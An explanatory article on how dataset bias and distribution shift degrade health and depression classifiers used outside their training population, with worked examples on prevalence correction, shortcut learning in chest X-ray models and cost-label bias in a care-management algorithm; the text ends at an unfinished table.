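# Dataset bias and the use of health and mental-health classifiers outside the population they were trained on

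## What does it mean for a classifier to work, and why does that depend on the people it is used on?

A medical classifier is a statistical model that assigns a patient to a category, such as "depressed" or "not depressed", based on patterns in the records of earlier patients. Those earlier patients are the training population, and their records reflect where and when they were seen and how their answers and diagnoses were recorded. The target population is the people on whom a hospital or practice later uses the model. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between what the training records show and what is true of the target population. It is a common reason why a classifier with excellent published results performs worse than expected when others use it.

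Whether a classifier works depends on what it is used for and on whom. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems ranging from simple prediction models to AI agents, ties a diagnostic model's validity to its intended use, its target population, how severe and how common the disease is in that population, and the threshold at which the model operates, among other things. Little of this is specific to AI. Physicians faced the same problem with blood tests and exercise tests decades ago, and most of the arithmetic comes from their work.

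### From a record to an alarm

Suppose a specialist clinic for mood disorders has trained a classifier to identify depressed patients using an intake form and a short recorded conversation. The results are good, and the developer now offers the model to a general practice, where the doctors want to use it on every patient.

The developer had a set of features, written x, for each clinic patient: answers about sleep and appetite, age, choice of words, and the length of pauses in speech. Each patient also had a label, y, which was 1 if the patient was depressed and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match these labels as closely as possible. The trained model then uses a new patient's features to compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags a patient who scores 0.7 but not one who scores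 0.4.

The label a classifier is trained to predict is often less certain than the word "depressed" suggests. *Multimodal AI for Same-Session Estimation of PHQ-9 Screen-Positive Status*, for example, describes a classifier for interviews of about half an hour with a counsellor. The classifier predicts whether the participant screened positive, in the same session, on the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire about depressive symptoms. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that the usual PHQ-9 cut-off identifies 85% of the people whom a diagnostic interview would identify as depressed and correctly rules out 85% of the rest. A model that predicted the questionnaire result perfectly would make the same errors.

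Choosing a threshold is primarily a medical decision rather than a statistical one, because it determines how many false alarms a clinic will accept for each case it finds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A 10% threshold is common for ADNEX, and it means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one on a patient with cancer. Clinicians from different countries gave a range from 5% to 40% when asked which thresholds they would consider. The stakes look different for depression, where a false alarm may lead to a follow-up conversation or a needless prescription and a missed case may mean months of untreated illness, and two practices could reasonably choose different thresholds.

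### Measures of performance

Take 1,000 patients of the specialist clinic, of whom 300 are depressed. At the chosen threshold the model flags 240 of the 300 and misses 60. It also flags 70 of the 700 who are not depressed.

Sensitivity is the share of depressed patients whom the model flags, here 240 of 300, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of non-depressed patients whom it leaves unflagged, here 630 of 700, or 0.90. Both take the patient's true condition as given, but nobody knows it at the time of the test. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are depressed, here 240 of 310, or 0.77. Van Calster and colleagues consider this kind of figure more clinically relevant. A doctor sees the flag and wants to know whether the patient is depressed.

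Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is 87% in the clinic. That is only 17 points better than a rule that calls nobody depressed, which would reach 70% in the clinic and 97% in a population where only 3% are ill. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, removes the advantage such a rule gets when most people are not depressed. It is 0.5 for the rule and 0.85 for the model in the clinic.

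Papers on machine learning often report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity (0.79 for the clinic's model). F1 leaves out the patients whom the model correctly clears, so it can make a model look better than it is where the condition is common. For example, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative study of an ai-based visual psychophysiological analysis platform and self-report scales*, tested a tool that estimates depression risk from tiny head movements on video. Psychiatrists put 73 of 98 outpatients at moderate or higher risk of depression. The tool flagged 70 of these 73, but also 24 of the other 25, so at the threshold used, a flag gave almost no information about a patient's risk. Its F1 was still 0.838, higher than the 0.813 of a self-report questionnaire, though flagging all 98 patients without examining them would have given 0.854. Balanced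 accuracy was about 0.50 for the tool and 0.64 for the questionnaire. Zhu and colleagues also report a higher AUC for the tool, so it might have done better at another threshold.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, which had an AUC of 0.91 in their data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman's probability would then exceed 1%, far below the 10% threshold for extensive surgery.

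Such a division destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a score of 0.70, about 70% should turn out to be depressed. A model can rank patients well for years while being badly calibrated. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe how EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. But its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so by the end it overestimated the risk more than twofold on average.

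### Kinds of validation

Each of these figures is measured on a particular set of patients, and its usefulness depends on who they were. Internal validation tests a classifier on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The clinic's developer might set aside a fifth of the records, train on the rest, and then test on the records set aside. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. The developer splits the records into, say, five parts and trains five times, each time testing on the part left out. Both procedures guard against overfitting, which happens when a flexible model fits chance patterns in its training examples so closely that it fails on other patients. Neither shows how well the classifier would work in the general practice, because every patient in the test came from the specialist clinic.

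External validation uses patients from another place, period or population. A good result there is much stronger evidence than a good result on patients like those in the training data, though weaker than people tend to assume. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external study a snapshot, and cite a model of death from COVID-19 that was tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its pooled AUC was a respectable 0.77, but the range to expect in a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied far more. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths in a new cohort could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, or from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many.

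Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, observe that datasets collected independently may share the same distortion. If severely ill people are hard to recruit, two separate studies will both have too few of them, and their results will agree even though neither study represents the patients seen in ordinary practice.

The remaining test is local validation, which checks the model on patients at the site that will use it. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this before any site adopts a model, and they would drop the phrase "externally valid". Of these tests, only local validation would let the doctors at the general practice answer their own question.

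### Three kinds of dataset shift

To say what may differ between the clinic and the practice, it helps to write the data as a joint distribution, P(x, y), the probability of meeting a patient with features x and label y. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution in the training data and the one in use. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

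The left-hand split consists of how common each kind of record is, P(x), and how likely depression is given the record, P(y | x). The right-hand split consists of how common depression is, P(y), and what the records of depressed and non-depressed patients look like, P(x | y). A classifier's score estimates P(y | x).

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the practice sees far more pensioners than the clinic, but a seventy-year-old with given answers is just as likely to be depressed in either place. The scores then remain correct in principle, provided the model learned the relation properly for older people, though it may have seen few of them. Dockès and colleagues tested this by training models to predict who smoked in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Models trained on a young sample did worse on older participants than models trained on an old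 one. Giving more weight to the training examples most typical of the test population helped a simple linear model, but it harmed a flexible one that had already learned the relation at all ages.

In prevalence shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, depression is rarer in the practice than in the clinic, but people who have it talk, sleep and answer questions in the same way in both. Prevalence often differs greatly between populations. *The value of screening in patient populations with high prevalence* (Goldberg, 2014) quotes a World Health Organization study of people attending general health care, which found a psychological disorder in 52.5% of them in Santiago de Chile, 11.9% in Seattle, and fewer than 10% in Verona, Nagasaki and Shanghai.

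Concept shift is a change in how likely the outcome is given the same input. For example, tiredness and broken sleep are fair evidence of depression in a 40-year-old man but much weaker evidence in a woman who is five months pregnant, because pregnancy itself causes them. Changing how the outcome is labelled has the same effect. If one clinic labels patients by psychiatric interview and another by questionnaire, identical patients can receive different labels.

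P(y | x) also changes under prevalence shift, because the same answers indicate a lower probability of illness where the illness is rare. The new prevalence fully determines that change, whereas *Shift Happens* (2021) describes concept shift as a change in the relation between x and y "in an unknown way". *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the usual definition of covariate shift allows P(y) to change, so covariate and prevalence shift can overlap.

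### The same model at two prevalences

If the practice runs the clinic's model on 1,000 of its own patients, 3% of whom are depressed, the model will flag 24 of the 30 depressed patients and 97 of the 970 others. This assumes for now that sensitivity and specificity are the same as at the clinic.

| | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, per 1,000 patients | 300 | 30 |
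| Depressed and flagged | 240 | 24 |
| Depressed and missed | 60 | 6 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 70 | 97 |
| Positive predictive value | 77% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.32 |

About three in four flags are correct in the clinic, but only one in five is correct in the practice. The model catches the same share of depressed patients at both sites and wrongly flags the same share of the others, but in the practice the others outnumber the depressed by more than thirty to one. AUC does not change either, because it compares cases with non-cases regardless of how many there are of each. A developer who reported only AUC or balanced accuracy would see no difference between the two sites, and one who reported plain accuracy would see a small improvement in the practice.

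A prevalence of 3% is at the low end of what a general practice could expect if it screens only people without a diagnosis, the group in which screening can find new cases. *Risk of Bias from Inclusion of Currently Diagnosed or Treated Patients* reports that 5–10% of primary care patients have major depression and that about half of them go unrecognised, so roughly 3–5% of the people screened would be depressed. Goldberg gives the example of a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, which has a positive predictive value of 40% at a prevalence of 10% and about 83% at a prevalence of 45%. He concludes that screening for depression is more useful in populations where depression is common.

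A classifier can also have a high positive predictive value only because the condition is common in the sample. Wiley and colleagues trained a model to detect depressive symptoms from the voices of pregnant women and combined it with data on their neighbourhoods. Its AUC was 0.494, no better than chance. Its positive predictive value was still 56%, because 56% of the women in the sample screened positive and a flag from the model did not change that probability. Recalculated for a prevalence of 12%, the positive predictive value falls to 12%.

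*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) measured how much image classifiers' scores on development test data can differ from their scores on deployment data when the class balance changes. F1 differed by up to 0.46, and by up to 0.35 even after recalibration.

A predictive value of 20% can still be useful. *A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis* cites evidence that general practitioners identify 47.3% of depressed patients, with a specificity of 81.3%. At those rates, they would find about 14 cases among the same 1,000 patients and wrongly suspect depression in 181 others, a predictive value near 7%. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different patients at different practices, but 7% is still a better benchmark for this practice than the clinic's 77%.

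### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

If only prevalence has changed, the practice can correct the scores by hand using the odds form of Bayes' rule. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.

A clinic patient with a calibrated score of 0.70 has odds of depression of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Those odds partly reflect how common depression is in the clinic, where the prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Dividing 2.33 by 0.43 gives a likelihood ratio of 5.44, which means that the patient's answers are 5.44 times as common among depressed patients as among the others. In the practice, the prior odds are 0.03/0.97, or 0.031. Multiplying these by 5.44 gives a patient with the same answers odds of 0.168, or a probability of about 0.14.

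So the same answers that meant a 70% chance of depression in the clinic mean a 14% chance in the practice. A patient in the practice who scores 0.5, the clinic's threshold, has about a 7% chance of depression. If the doctors wanted a flag to mean "more likely depressed than not", they would have to raise the threshold for uncorrected scores to 0.93.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the same correction in compact form and shows how to estimate a model's accuracy at the new prevalence from the old test data. The method is also used outside psychiatry. To predict antibiotic resistance before the laboratory result arrives, *ARMD-Predict* (2026) extracts a likelihood ratio for each patient and combines it with the local rate of resistance. To test this, its developers trained a model on three hospital sites at a time and applied it to the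 fourth.

This arithmetic requires two conditions. The score must already be calibrated, because otherwise 0.70 does not correspond to odds of 2.33 and the rest of the calculation is meaningless. Depression must also look the same in both groups, meaning that P(x | y) does not change between them, either for people with depression or for people without it.

The second condition depends on what causes what, which the clinic's data alone cannot establish. Flores and colleagues defend it for cases where the illness causes the features, as an infection causes a fever, so that a population with less illness has fewer people showing its signs. Where the features cause the outcome, covariate shift is the more natural assumption, and the score needs no correction. The practice patient's chance of depression is 14% under the second condition but still 70% under covariate shift, and the lower rate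 of depression in the practice does not show which assumption is right. A real intake form includes both kinds of feature. Slow speech and early waking are effects of depression, while bereavement and job loss are more plausibly among its causes, so the correction is an approximation even in favourable cases.

There is also direct evidence that illness often looks different in the two groups. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, and an imperfect test mostly misclassifies people near that cut-off. Where the disease is rare, a larger share of the people who have it are just past the cut-off, so sensitivity falls. Healthy people are further below the cut-off on average, so specificity rises. In their simulation, both measures varied by about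 30% as prevalence changed. The pattern is less regular in real tests. In a review they cite of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three had a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

In their worked example, a primary care doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection. A study comparing patients of an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients of an orthopaedic clinic found a sensitivity and a specificity of 97% each. At the 10% prevalence in primary care, these give a positive predictive value of 78%. A study of the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a predictive value of only 50% at the same prevalence. A doctor who took the first study's figures and adjusted only for prevalence would therefore substantially overestimate the predictive value.

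The depression classifier is subject to the same effect, since people reach a specialist clinic partly because their illness is severe. Suppose that in the practice its sensitivity fell to 0.60 and its specificity rose to 0.95. It would then find 18 of the 30 depressed patients and raise about 49 false alarms. Its predictive value would rise from 20% to 27%, but it would miss 12 depressed patients instead of 6. AUC can also change with the mix of patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that it tends to be lower where patients resemble one another, because they are harder to tell apart.

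### Why concept shift admits no such arithmetic

The prior-odds correction is possible because the practice is missing only the local prevalence, which it can estimate from a modest sample. Under concept shift, the practice no longer knows how the features relate to the outcome. Suppose tiredness goes with a 60% chance of depression in the clinic but a 20% chance among pregnant women, while frequent crying goes with the same chance in both groups. No single factor can correct the old scores, because the right adjustment depends on the pattern of answers and can't be learned from the old data. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, call this the most severe form of shift for that reason, and list changes in diagnostic criteria, guidelines and outcome definitions among its causes.

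Fixing this requires new labels, or assumptions strong enough to replace them. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes a change in how annotators assign labels from a change in how the disease shows itself in the body. According to the paper, the first would require a tedious recalibration or partial repetition of the labelling, and neither can be corrected without strong assumptions about the form of the difference. Unlabelled records are of little help, because P(y | x) can change while P(x) stays the same. The practice could find that its patients' answers have the same distribution as the clinic's and still have a model whose scores were wrong.

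Something close to this happened in the study by Wiley and colleagues, which tested an existing model alongside their own. The existing model had been trained on the voices of about 35,000 people and had reached an AUC of about 0.71 on recordings of general psychiatric interviews. The pregnant participants had filled in two questionnaires in the same session as the recordings, so the researchers could keep the women, the voices and the model the same and change only the label. The AUC was 0.510 when the label came from a version of the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts, and 0.645 when it came from a modified form of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which puts less weight on bodily symptoms. The comparison was not part of the original plan, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.135 is wide, from 0.019 to 0.248. The model's scores were associated with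 reports of crying, sadness and feeling overwhelmed, and not with the PHQ's bodily symptoms, though only the link with crying remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A prior-odds correction could not have improved the AUC of 0.510, because it raises or lowers all the scores without changing their order, and that order was hardly better than chance.

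## How does a bias in the data become a bias in the model?

Ordinary training is enough to carry the peculiarities of a dataset into a classifier, and nobody has to make a mistake along the way. Training searches for the model settings, written θ, that make the average error over the n training examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here f_θ(x_i) is the model's score for patient i, y_i is that patient's label, and the loss is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The formula doesn't distinguish medical evidence from anything else in the record. A cloudy patch on a lung and a metal marker in the corner of the X-ray are both part of the input x_i, and either can influence the score if using it lowers the average loss. Mathias Unberath, who works on AI-assisted medicine at Johns Hopkins University, says in The Jerusalem Post's *New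 tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) that "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction."

Classifiers are usually trained to minimize log loss, which is lowest when their scores equal P(y | x) in the training data. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss in training and still be wrong about other patients. Bias can come from the choice of patients, the way staff measure them, or the label. It can also come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the illness.

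### Who gets into the data

A dataset contains only people who were referred, examined and recorded. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% in an Indiana network. Part of the gap arose because most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients.

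The odds correction described earlier would repair the scores if only prevalence differed, but it cannot make up for a lack of training data on some patients. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients are over 80, and its model misclassifies 30% of them but only 10% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 10.4%. Reducing the error rate for the oldest patients to 10% would lower the overall rate by only 0.4 percentage points, so a serious failure in a small group hardly affects the quantity that training minimises.

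### How staff measure them

Mount Sinai's inpatient wards used Konica Minolta scanners and its emergency department used Fujifilm scanners. The hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand, after a neural network had identified the correct department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of the scanner gave some information about the diagnosis.

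Bias in measurement can also come from the decision whether to measure something. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) examined 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death. Many of the attributes that a model could most easily recover from the data were missing values, such as a missing temperature. Doctors order tests partly on suspicion, so a missing value can reflect a doctor's opinion of the patient, and a hospital with different rules for ordering tests will have different missing values. Similarly, the interviewer's questions in a recorded interview can reveal the diagnosis.

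### What the label records

The three hospital systems' pneumonia labels also came from different methods. Human curators read the Indiana reports. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a text classifier on 405 hand-labelled reports, and it counted a report as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The same X-ray could therefore be labelled positive for pneumonia at Mount Sinai but negative in Indiana.

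A model learns systematic mistakes in its labels because reproducing them lowers the loss, whereas random mistakes mostly add noise. If the doctors at a clinic tend to overlook depression in men, a classifier trained on their diagnoses will tend to miss it too, and a test against those same diagnoses will count its misses as correct answers. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome.

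### Shortcuts

Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many of the NIH X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to find the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. In an emergency department, such a model would miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no tube because they haven't been diagnosed yet. It might even pass external validation, since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes.

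The Jerusalem Post describes a skin-image model that learned to associate clinicians' pen marks with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives on images with marks. It also describes a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The two clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often photographed lesions beside a ruler. A model trained on these images could learn to treat the camera or ruler as a sign of cancer, and those cues would be missing from a photo of a mole taken with a phone.

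### A worked example with two hospitals

Pooling data from several sites can create a shortcut even when each site's data are sound. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays, and 340 patients at A have pneumonia but only 10 at B do. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every A patient a high score and every B patient a low one.

The pooled data contain 350 cases and 1,650 non-cases, which give the AUC 577,500 pairs to count:

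| Case from | Non-case from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 336,600 | Correct order |
| A or B | The same hospital | 234,300 | Tie, counts half |
| B | A | 6,600 | Wrong order |

The AUC is (336,600 + 117,150) / 577,500, or about 0.79. Within either hospital, all patients have the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. Held-out data from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the AUC would be about 0.79 there too.

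Real models usually combine a shortcut with some medical evidence. If a model still ranked every A patient above every B patient, but also used evidence from the lungs well enough to reach an AUC of 0.75 within each hospital, its pooled AUC would be about 0.89. A doctor at either hospital would benefit only from the within-hospital performance, an AUC of 0.75.

Training favours the shortcut because it lowers the loss. A model that predicts the overall prevalence of 17.5% for all 2,000 patients has an average log loss of 0.464. A model that uses no information about the lungs but predicts 34% for A patients and 1% for B patients has an average log loss of 0.349, a quarter lower.

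This is not a mistake as long as the model is used only in those two hospitals. Suppose a shadow is five times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in those without. By the odds rule, a patient with that shadow has a 72% chance of pneumonia at A and about a 5% chance at B, so a model that can distinguish the hospitals should give different answers. But at a third hospital with A's type of scanner and B's prevalence, it would report 72% for patients whose real chance was about 5%.

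### What Zech and colleagues found

The example simplifies data from Zech and colleagues, who trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai, from the NIH, and from both together. The joint model reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from the two sites combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. The models trained at a single site scored 0.802 and 0.750 on their own patients, so pooling the data brought almost no benefit at either hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by how common pneumonia was at their hospital scored 0.861 on the combined data. This is higher than the 0.79 in the example mainly because the NIH, where pneumonia was rare, supplied most of the X-rays.

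A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right were among the best clues, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

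A network can recognise the hospital, but the pneumonia model may not have used that information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sites. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from each site and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two sites | AUC in Indiana |
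|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model performed at the two training sites, but its performance on the Indiana data did not improve. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the researchers did not fix an analysis plan in advance. Still, the gains at the training sites were statistically clear in all four unbalanced cohorts, which is close to an experimental demonstration that the model used the site to predict the diagnosis.

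### COVID-19 and the choice of comparison images

Early in the pandemic, developers often collected X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of people without the disease from another. This is the two-hospital example with prevalences of 100% and 0%, where a model that recognises only the source has an AUC of 1. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed that such models relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed at new hospitals. Drenkow and colleagues cite the work as a case in which researchers had to inspect the images manually to find the shortcut, which was digital watermarks.

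### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of a biased label involves the commercial risk scores that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores, inputs and outcomes of one widely used algorithm for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

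The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm's label was the next year's medical costs. By that label, it treated Black and White patients alike. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. These laboratory and clinical values matter because the number of diagnoses depends on how often people see a doctor.

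The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues give several likely reasons, including the obstacles poorer patients face in reaching care even when insured, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a more accurate prediction of cost would still have underestimated Black patients' need for care.

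To isolate the effect of the label, researchers trained new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only what the models predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% were Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying high-cost patients, but this is a small loss for a programme that aims to help the sickest. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

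Doctors' judgement corrected little of this bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been Black if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer. The manufacturer found the same disparity in its own national data, and a label that combined health with cost removed most of the disparity.

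Modenesi and colleagues reexamined the case in 2026, using synthetic records that the original researchers had released. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compared it with the recorded number, overall and within groups of similar patients. Overall, the average prediction was 1.35 conditions and the recorded average was 1.36. But the score predicted 0.78 conditions too few in a group with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and too many in the four healthier groups. Black patients were overrepresented in the underestimated group (49% of their records, against 33% for White patients), and within that group the score underestimated their illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. A model trained on health instead of cost reduced the overall racial gap to 0.13 conditions. They also found that a model trained on cost overestimated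 women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, while the model trained on health did not. Because the records are synthetic, the exact figures may not hold for the original patients.

In testimony printed in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (2026), Obermeyer urged the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to focus its approach on whether an AI system predicts what it is supposed to predict, in populations that resemble the whole country. But Runquist (2026) writes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that health systems are adopting AI faster than the governance they need to detect inequity.

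### Public statements as a stand-in for a diagnosis

Clinical diagnoses are confidential and slow to collect, so mental-health researchers often use labels that are easier to get, such as social media posts in which people say they have a disorder. Ernala and colleagues examined this practice for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019). They trained classifiers on three common substitutes for a diagnosis, including these self-reports, and then tested them on patients with a clinical diagnosis. The classifiers did well on held-out data with the same kind of label they were trained on, but poorly on the patients.

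People who announce a diagnosis in public differ from most patients, and a model trained on their words may learn how people talk about an illness rather than how the illness affects the way they talk. A depression classifier trained on posts that mention a diagnosis could have both problems.

### Why a larger dataset from the same source does not help

Collecting more records reduces random error but does not by itself remove bias. In the two-hospital example, 100,000 X-rays from each hospital would give a far more precise estimate of the shortcut's AUC, but the estimate would still be 0.79. The share of pneumonia at each site would be the same, so recognising the site would improve the model's predictions just as much. Likewise, with millions more insurance claims, a cost model would predict the cost of Black patients' care more precisely. More data can even make matters worse, because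 biases in a very large dataset are more likely to go undetected, as Drenkow and colleagues note.

Data from a single institution can also change over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on one collection of X-rays from a single institution. It reached an AUC of 0.76 on held-out patients from that collection and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which ran almost a year longer.

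Data from a different source can help if the source does not predict the label. Zech and colleagues saw no drop in performance in Indiana when both training sites had the same prevalence. Even their joint model trained on sites with different prevalence scored 0.815 there, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the single-site models, though with so few cases the difference could be chance. The extra hospital may well have improved the model, but by much less than one would infer from the score of 0.931.

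### Why deleting race or site may not delete the information

Withholding a variable such as race from a model removes the information only if nothing else in the record carries it, and medical records contain a lot of overlapping information. The cost algorithm was biased even though race was not among its inputs. Cropping the metal markers out of the NIH X-rays would leave dozens of regions that identify the hospital. Drenkow and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recognised patients' race from medical images. In their own study of doctors' notes, the clinical specialty could indicate a patient's sex or race, because every patient in obstetrics and gynaecology was female and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black.

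A biased label can bias a model even if the model does not infer race. A patient who makes few visits has low costs, so a model that predicts costs well will give that patient a low score, whatever the reason for the few visits. The only way to fix this is to train the model to predict a different label.

Leaving race out of an algorithm can also do harm. *Evaluating Long-Term Health Disparity Impacts of Clinical Algorithms* describes a simulation of a cancer treatment algorithm that improved average health and narrowed the gap between racial groups. Removing race from the algorithm hardly changed average health, but 13% fewer Black patients received treatment, and the gap widened by 0.13 quality-adjusted life years, a unit that combines length and quality of life. But Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* cites studies in which adding indicators for marginalised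 groups to a payment formula reinforced inequities in spending.

The two findings are compatible because the labels differ. When the label measures health reasonably well, race can help a model correct for the fact that the same record implies different risks in different groups, but race helps a model trained to predict spending copy the spending gap. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have given up race-based tools, but whether removing race from a given tool helps patients depends on what the tool predicts.

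### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

Researchers found most of the shortcuts above by looking at images or noticing a suspicious result. G-AUDIT, the tool that The Jerusalem Post reported on in August 2026, is an attempt to search for shortcuts more systematically, before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Drenkow and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and the FDA describe it in their paper. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version that covered only medical images, while G-AUDIT also handles text and tables.

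For each recorded attribute, such as age, clinic or camera, G-AUDIT measures two things. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, expressed as mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the two-hospital example, the difference between them is the drop in log loss from 0.464 to 0.349, or 0.115. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance.) Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the image, text or table. To measure it, the researchers train a model to predict the attribute and test it on held-out records. An attribute is a potential shortcut only if it scores high on both measures. A hospital's name predicts pneumonia, but a model can't use it as a shortcut if the X-ray contains no trace of the hospital.

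A model might infer an attribute from the disease itself. If malignant lesions are more common in old people, a network that recognises malignancy can guess age better than chance without finding any other sign of age. Where the disease produces the features, G-AUDIT therefore trains separate attribute detectors for patients with and without the disease.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignancy as the label:

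| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
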